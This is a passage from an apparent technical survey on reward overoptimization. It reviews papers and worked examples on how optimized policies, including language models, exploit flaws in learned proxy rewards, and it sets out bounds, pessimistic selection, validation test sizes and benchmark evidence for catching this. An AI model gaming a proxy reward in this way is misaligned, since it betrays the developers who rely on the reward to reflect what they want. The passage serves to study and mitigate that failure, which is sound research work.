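Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee, because it makes any response at most $n$ times as likely. At $n$ = 1,000, the flawed response in the example has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. At $n$ = 1,000,000, the limit rises to 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

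### Coverage and pessimism

A better algorithm cannot remove all of the loss from an imperfect proxy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that draw responses from a base policy and choose among them using a reward model. The reward model's error $\varepsilon$ is the root mean square difference between its reward and the true reward on the base policy's responses. Coverage compares the base policy with a better policy that the developer would like to match. It is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the better policy's responses. Coverage equals $\chi^2 + 1$, and a high value means that the base policy rarely gives the responses the developer wants.

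They prove that for any selection method and any achievable coverage $C$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of such a policy by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the desired policy gives only responses from a group that the base policy produces 1% of the time. Then $C$ = 100, and the unavoidable shortfall is 0.125 in the worst case, however many responses the method draws. The penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound has the same form, a measure of error times the square root of the divergence, so its growth with distance reflects a real limit on what can be learned from the proxy.

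Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-$n$ can be as good as any method if the developer tunes $n$ and no desired response is too rare under the base policy. If coverage is good only on average, best-of-$n$ can fall short of the best possible guarantee even with a well-chosen $n$.

Their alternative applies a $\chi^2$ penalty while choosing a response, without retraining the model. It accepts or rejects sampled responses at random so that the accepted ones approximately follow the best policy under the penalty. They call this pessimism, because it gives little weight to high scores on responses so rare that the reward model could be badly wrong about them. Its guarantee matches the best possible one up to a constant factor, and drawing more responses doesn't eventually weaken it. On a set of school-level math problems, best-of-$n$ accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while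 the new method's accuracy didn't fall.

With this method, the difficulty is in choosing the strength of the penalty instead of $n$. A good choice depends on how large the reward model's errors are, and measuring those errors requires some true rewards.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on the base policy's behavior. They then look for the policy whose true return would be highest if the worst of these were the true reward. If $g$ is the gain in proxy return in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true return is

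$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the three-action example, the worst-case changes in return are +0.45 at the first boundary and −0.34 at the proxy optimum, which match the actual changes. They match because, with three actions, only the original reward and its mirror image have the right correlation with the proxy. Both rewards give the same return at the first boundary, and the original gives the lower return at the proxy optimum. The policy at the first boundary has the best worst case, and Karwowski and colleagues' rule also stops there.

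This bound is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies, because both bounds are positive exactly when $g$ is larger than $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The tighter bound can still lead to a different choice of policy, and it gives a better estimate of the possible loss.

Liu and colleagues trained policies for the worst case in the same five environments and compared them with policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They also more thoroughly trained the network that estimates the occupancy ratio. Their base policies scored differently from those in the earlier table, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful. Insulin scores are again in thousands.

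| Environment | Base policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst-case method | Worst case for that policy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −63 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −0.1 |

The worst-case method beat the base policy on the actual true reward in all five environments, though the older method did better in three. But none of its policies was guaranteed to improve on the base policy, because all the values in the last column are negative. The base policy would score 0 there whatever the true reward, so an exact solution could never score below 0. Training therefore didn't find the policy with the best worst case. The last column also leaves out behavior that the base policy never showed, for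 which the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

The method requires the developer to assume a correlation in advance. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This procedure avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the assumed correlation is right, because assuming a higher one makes the worst case milder for any policy that has gained proxy reward.

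They suggest estimating the correlation from a sample of the base policy's behavior with known true rewards, then using the lower end of a confidence interval. This can fail badly when the errors are rare. If the base policy takes action 1 once in every 1,000 actions, a sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of missing it. When that happens, the two rewards correlate perfectly in the sample, and both bounds give a gain of 1.28 standard deviations for always taking action 1, which actually loses 0.43.

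## Does passing a validation test justify strong optimization?

A guarantee based on the base policy's behavior is only as good as the test of that behavior. Before optimizing a learned reward, a developer can check its accuracy on held-out comparisons, or check whether it predicts behavior correctly after a modest change of environment. After optimizing it, the developer can measure the true performance of the resulting policy. Each test samples different behavior:

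| Test | Behavior it samples |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Responses from whichever policies supplied the comparisons, often the base policy |
| Prediction in a changed environment | What demonstrators or newly trained policies do in the new environment |
| True performance after optimization | What one optimized policy does at the pressure already applied |

The robot rewards that Tien and colleagues studied did well on held-out comparisons, but the policies optimized for them failed because of causal confusion. Testing a learned reward in a changed environment can expose such a mistake earlier. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward networks trained on images of small grid worlds, using the true rewards of an expert's moves. In one environment, the learned reward closely matched the true one on the expert's moves, but a map of the pixels it relied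 on suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a modified environment, the same reward would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of 0.

### How large a test must be to find rare failures

Suppose the base policy produces a certain failure once in 10,000 responses. A test of 5,000 responses has a 61% chance of missing it ($0.9999^{5000}$). Best-of-60,000 sampling has a 99.8% chance of including the failure among its candidates ($1 - 0.9999^{60000}$), and picks it if the proxy scores it highest.

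If a test of $N$ responses finds no failures, a developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/N$, because failures at that rate would have only a 5% chance of being absent from the test. Best-of-$n$ makes any response at most $n$ times as likely, so its failure rate would be below $3n/N$. Keeping that bound below 1% requires 300 test responses per draw. A test of 5,000 responses with no failures therefore supports only about 17 draws, and 60,000 draws would require 18 million responses with no failures.

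Testing the selected responses takes just as many draws but far fewer human judgments. The developer can draw 60,000 responses to each of 300 prompts and ask people to check only the 300 selected responses. If none of them fails, the failure rate for selected responses is probably below 1%.

A test at lower pressure may also reveal the problem. With best-of-1,000, the same failure would appear in 9.5% of the winners, or about 29 out of 300. But if the base policy produces a failure only once in $10^{20}$ responses, no practical number of draws would contain it, though reinforcement learning might still reach it.

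### Which rewards predict the same behavior

Some rewards are impossible to tell apart with any amount of data from one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies these rewards for several kinds of data. If a demonstrator always acts optimally, every reward that makes the same actions optimal fits the data equally well. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who makes worse mistakes less often, provides more information because the frequency of each action shows how much better or worse it is than the others. Even then, two kinds of change to the reward leave all predictions the same. One is potential shaping, and the other moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

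For example, suppose a robot jumping over a stream lands on the far bank 90% of the time and in the water the other 10%. Reward A gives 1 for the bank and −9 for the water. Reward B gives −1 for the bank and 9 for the water. Jumping averages 0 under both, so if the rewards are otherwise the same, they predict the same behavior, including the same mistakes. If the stream widens and the robot falls in half the time, jumping averages −4 under reward A and 4 under reward B.

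Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the dynamics change. Whatever average rewards we choose for the affected actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the old environment perfectly. This holds even for tiny changes, but large errors then require extreme rewards. If the risk of falling in rises only from 10% to 11%, giving the jump an average reward of 4 requires a reward of −40 for the bank and 360 for the water. A developer who could justify a limit on the size of rewards could therefore rule out large errors from small changes.

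The result also requires the reward to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, none of it can be moved between next states.

Watching the demonstrator at the wider stream would distinguish reward A from reward B, because only a demonstrator with reward B would jump more often there. Changing something else, such as the scenery, would not distinguish them. Potential shaping remains undetectable if the discount factor stays the same, but it is harmless. In states that the demonstrator cannot reach in any of the environments, the learned reward depends only on how the learning algorithm generalizes.

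Pairwise comparisons can provide more information than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behavior determine the reward of every possible transition, provided that people's choices follow the Boltzmann model exactly. The randomness in the choices makes this possible, because how often a person prefers an option shows how much better it is. For example, a 73% preference implies that the option's total reward is one point higher. If a person always prefers A to B and B to C, we learn only the order and can't tell whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. Even perfect comparison data don't cover transitions that are impossible in the original environment, some of which may become possible if the environment changes.

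### The best case for trust

Data from enough different environments can determine a reward almost completely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on the state and action. They also assume that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for random action, with weight $\lambda$. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Then for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

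$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, and $v(s)$ is then the value of being in state $s$. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other 10 are the unknown values $v(s)$.

The ambiguity arises because a choice depends on both immediate and future reward. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and someone chooses a snack and a walk equally often. The two may be equally pleasant with no later effects, or the snack may be more pleasant now and the walk better in the long run. In a second environment, where both choices lead to the same next state, the person picks the snack 88% of the time. The snack's immediate reward is therefore two points higher, so the walk's future benefit in the first environment must also be worth two points.

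Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ sufficiently in their dynamics or discount factors. Each environment gives a formula for the same reward, with its own unknown state values. With 10 states and 4 actions, setting the two formulas equal gives 40 equations for 20 unknowns. The added constant doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies, so a developer could optimize this reward as strongly as possible in any environment with the same states and actions.

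This conclusion assumes that the developer knows the dynamics, the discount factors and the demonstrator's action probabilities in every state. It also assumes that the demonstrators in the two environments pursue the same reward and follow the assumed rule. A wrong guess about $\lambda$ is harmless if $\lambda$ is the same in both environments, because it only rescales the reward. There are more equations than unknowns, so they may have no solution if the assumptions are false, which provides a partial check. But a demonstrator who consistently pursues the wrong goal would pass this check, and the method would recover that goal.

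If the reward also depends on the next state, two environments may not be enough. Each environment gives only one average per action, so separating the rewards of 10 possible next states takes at least 10 environments.

The environments must also differ enough to keep estimation errors small. In the stream example, suppose the developer estimates the average reward for jumping in each environment, and the difference between the two estimates is off by 0.1 points. If the risks of falling in are 10% and 50%, the estimated gap between the rewards for the bank and the water is off by 0.25 points. If the risks are 10% and 11%, the gap is off by 10 points.

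### A good policy can come with a bad reward

Developers who use human comparisons to train a policy often train the reward network at the same time. People compare clips of the policy's behavior, the reward network learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. The reward may not be good even if the policy ends up behaving well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the final reward by freezing it and training new policies on it from scratch.

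In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With 8 million training steps, the compared clips came mostly from successful behavior, whereas with 1 million they covered good and bad behavior more evenly. The researchers suspect that the reward network in the longer runs had learned too little about poor behavior to guide a policy that starts out acting randomly.

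The researchers also used a small grid with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely went outside it, and the reward networks mistakenly gave high rewards to some of the states there. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about equally well in both cases, so testing only those would not have revealed the benefit of averaging.

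These environments were simple, and in the grid, training the original policy for longer didn't significantly increase failures. But the results show that testing an optimized policy gives good evidence about that policy and weaker evidence about its reward. A developer can rely on the test when deploying the tested policy, but needs a new one after using the same reward to train a larger model or to train the same model for longer.

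### Does accuracy predict the result of optimization?

Gao and colleagues suggested that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. Their setup favored validation because the test pairs came from the same base policy they later optimized. Public benchmarks instead use a fixed set of responses, often from other models.

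*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from other tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. This is good evidence that accuracy predicts the results of mild optimization (best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats).

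The benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. The weakest gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 all gave similarly good results when they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. They conclude that accuracy on the benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good PPO results. Because they reported the best checkpoint from each run, their results show how much each reward model could improve the policy, but not whether performance would decline under stronger optimization.

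Studies of older benchmarks found weaker relationships. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had a weak positive correlation with policy performance and that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. For a fixed testing budget, it recommends adding more responses per prompt instead of more prompts.

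The choice of test pairs matters a great deal. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 reward models on math problems, using correctness as the true reward. They plotted proxy and true reward for best-of-$n$ with up to 1,024 draws, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-reward curve. They call the result the degree of overoptimization, and they tested how well 16 benchmark designs predicted it. For one of their two policies, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was:

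| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 without feedback training | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 0.94 |

RewardBench uses the first design for math. Its human-written solutions were much shorter than the incorrect ones, so a reward model could do well by giving shorter answers higher scores. In the last design, a reward model got credit only if it scored all three correct answers above all three incorrect ones.

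The degree of overoptimization combines two ways that agreement can fail: true reward can rise more slowly than proxy reward, or it can fall. If true reward rises steadily at half the rate of proxy reward, the measure equals 1, even though optimization is still helping. A benchmark that predicts this measure well therefore doesn't necessarily predict when true reward will fall.

Kim and colleagues also found that the designs that best predicted the overoptimization measure were not the best at predicting PPO results. One design had an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, but with only 14 reward models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

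### Accuracy and the speed of training

Accuracy may predict best-of-$n$ results better than reinforcement-learning results because best-of-$n$ uses only the ranking of responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, the policy learns slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. The researchers prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the proxy reward over the initial policy's responses. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

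They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained several proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing the ranking.

| Proxy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Variance |
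|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking with small differences | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The negative correlations don't mean accuracy is harmful, because the experiment compared only seven rewards, including the perfectly accurate one the researchers had designed to make optimization slow. The researchers note that other sets of reward models can give different results.

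Slow training and overoptimization are also different problems. With the less accurate proxies, true reward rose faster at first but leveled off sooner, and it could fall if training continued. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's responses but not on the policy's own tended to cause this pattern. A developer planning strong optimization should therefore check especially how accurate the proxy is on the policy's own responses, and check again as the policy changes.

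### Forecasting the curve

A correlation between proxy and true reward can at most predict how true reward starts to change. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, also estimate how the curve bends. Their forecast for the gain in true reward at a KL divergence of $d$ is

$$A\sqrt{d} + Bd.$$

The constant $A$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the covariance of the two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy. $B$ depends on the true reward of responses whose proxy scores are far from average, with a correction for skewed scores. Two proxies with the same correlation with the true reward can therefore have different values of $B$ and different curves. The researchers estimated both constants from items that several people had rated, then successfully forecast the gain on other items, including summaries and translations.

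The forecasts cover only very weak optimization, up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. Even best-of-2 exceeds this, at 0.19 nats by the usual formula. In an experiment with DPO, the real gain was only about half of what ideal optimization would achieve at the same KL divergence.

Gans's example with three responses shows why the tested range matters. In this example, $A$ is 0.194 and $B$ is −0.0082. At 0.1 nats, the formula predicts a gain of 0.061, close to the actual 0.059. Extending the formula would put the peak at about 140 nats, but with a KL penalty, true reward peaks at 0.6 nats. The rare flawed response has little effect on the estimated constants, but it determines what happens under strong optimization. Choi and colleagues explicitly avoid forecasting outside the range they checked.

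Checking the highest-scoring responses separately may give more warning than an overall average. McKinney and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' (2022) finding that a reward model predicted human preferences less well on responses it scored higher. Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among the highest scores, so they compare the whole distributions. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict later performance better than averages do.

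### Distances between rewards

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can measure how far a learned reward is from it without training a policy. EPIC does this by correlating the two rewards after removing potential shaping, and a rough estimate took only 17 seconds in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. However, EPIC's chosen distribution of transitions ignores the environment's dynamics, and its method for removing shaping combines states that could never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* therefore describes EPIC as unreliable for learned rewards.

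EPIC ignores the dynamics, which can be an advantage if they might change. Rewards A and B in the stream example lead to the same behavior before the stream widens, but EPIC can still detect the difference between them because they give opposite scores to the bank and the water. This difference doesn't matter if the stream never changes.

EPIC limits how much true return a developer can lose, but the limit depends on the scale of the reward function. *STARC* (Skalse et al.) argues that the loss should be measured relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies. A guarantee of losing no more than 50 points is useless if that difference is only 10. *STARC* also proves that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

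The proposed distances take the dynamics and discount factor into account. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way, and it bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, relative to the range of achievable returns. But these bounds hold only for the dynamics used to calculate the distance. For example, the distance between rewards A and B is zero with the original stream but positive with the wider one.

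Computing either kind of distance requires the true reward, so both are most useful for comparing learning methods in simulations. For a language model, a developer would have to estimate the distance from a sample of responses that people have judged, and such a sample can miss rare failures.
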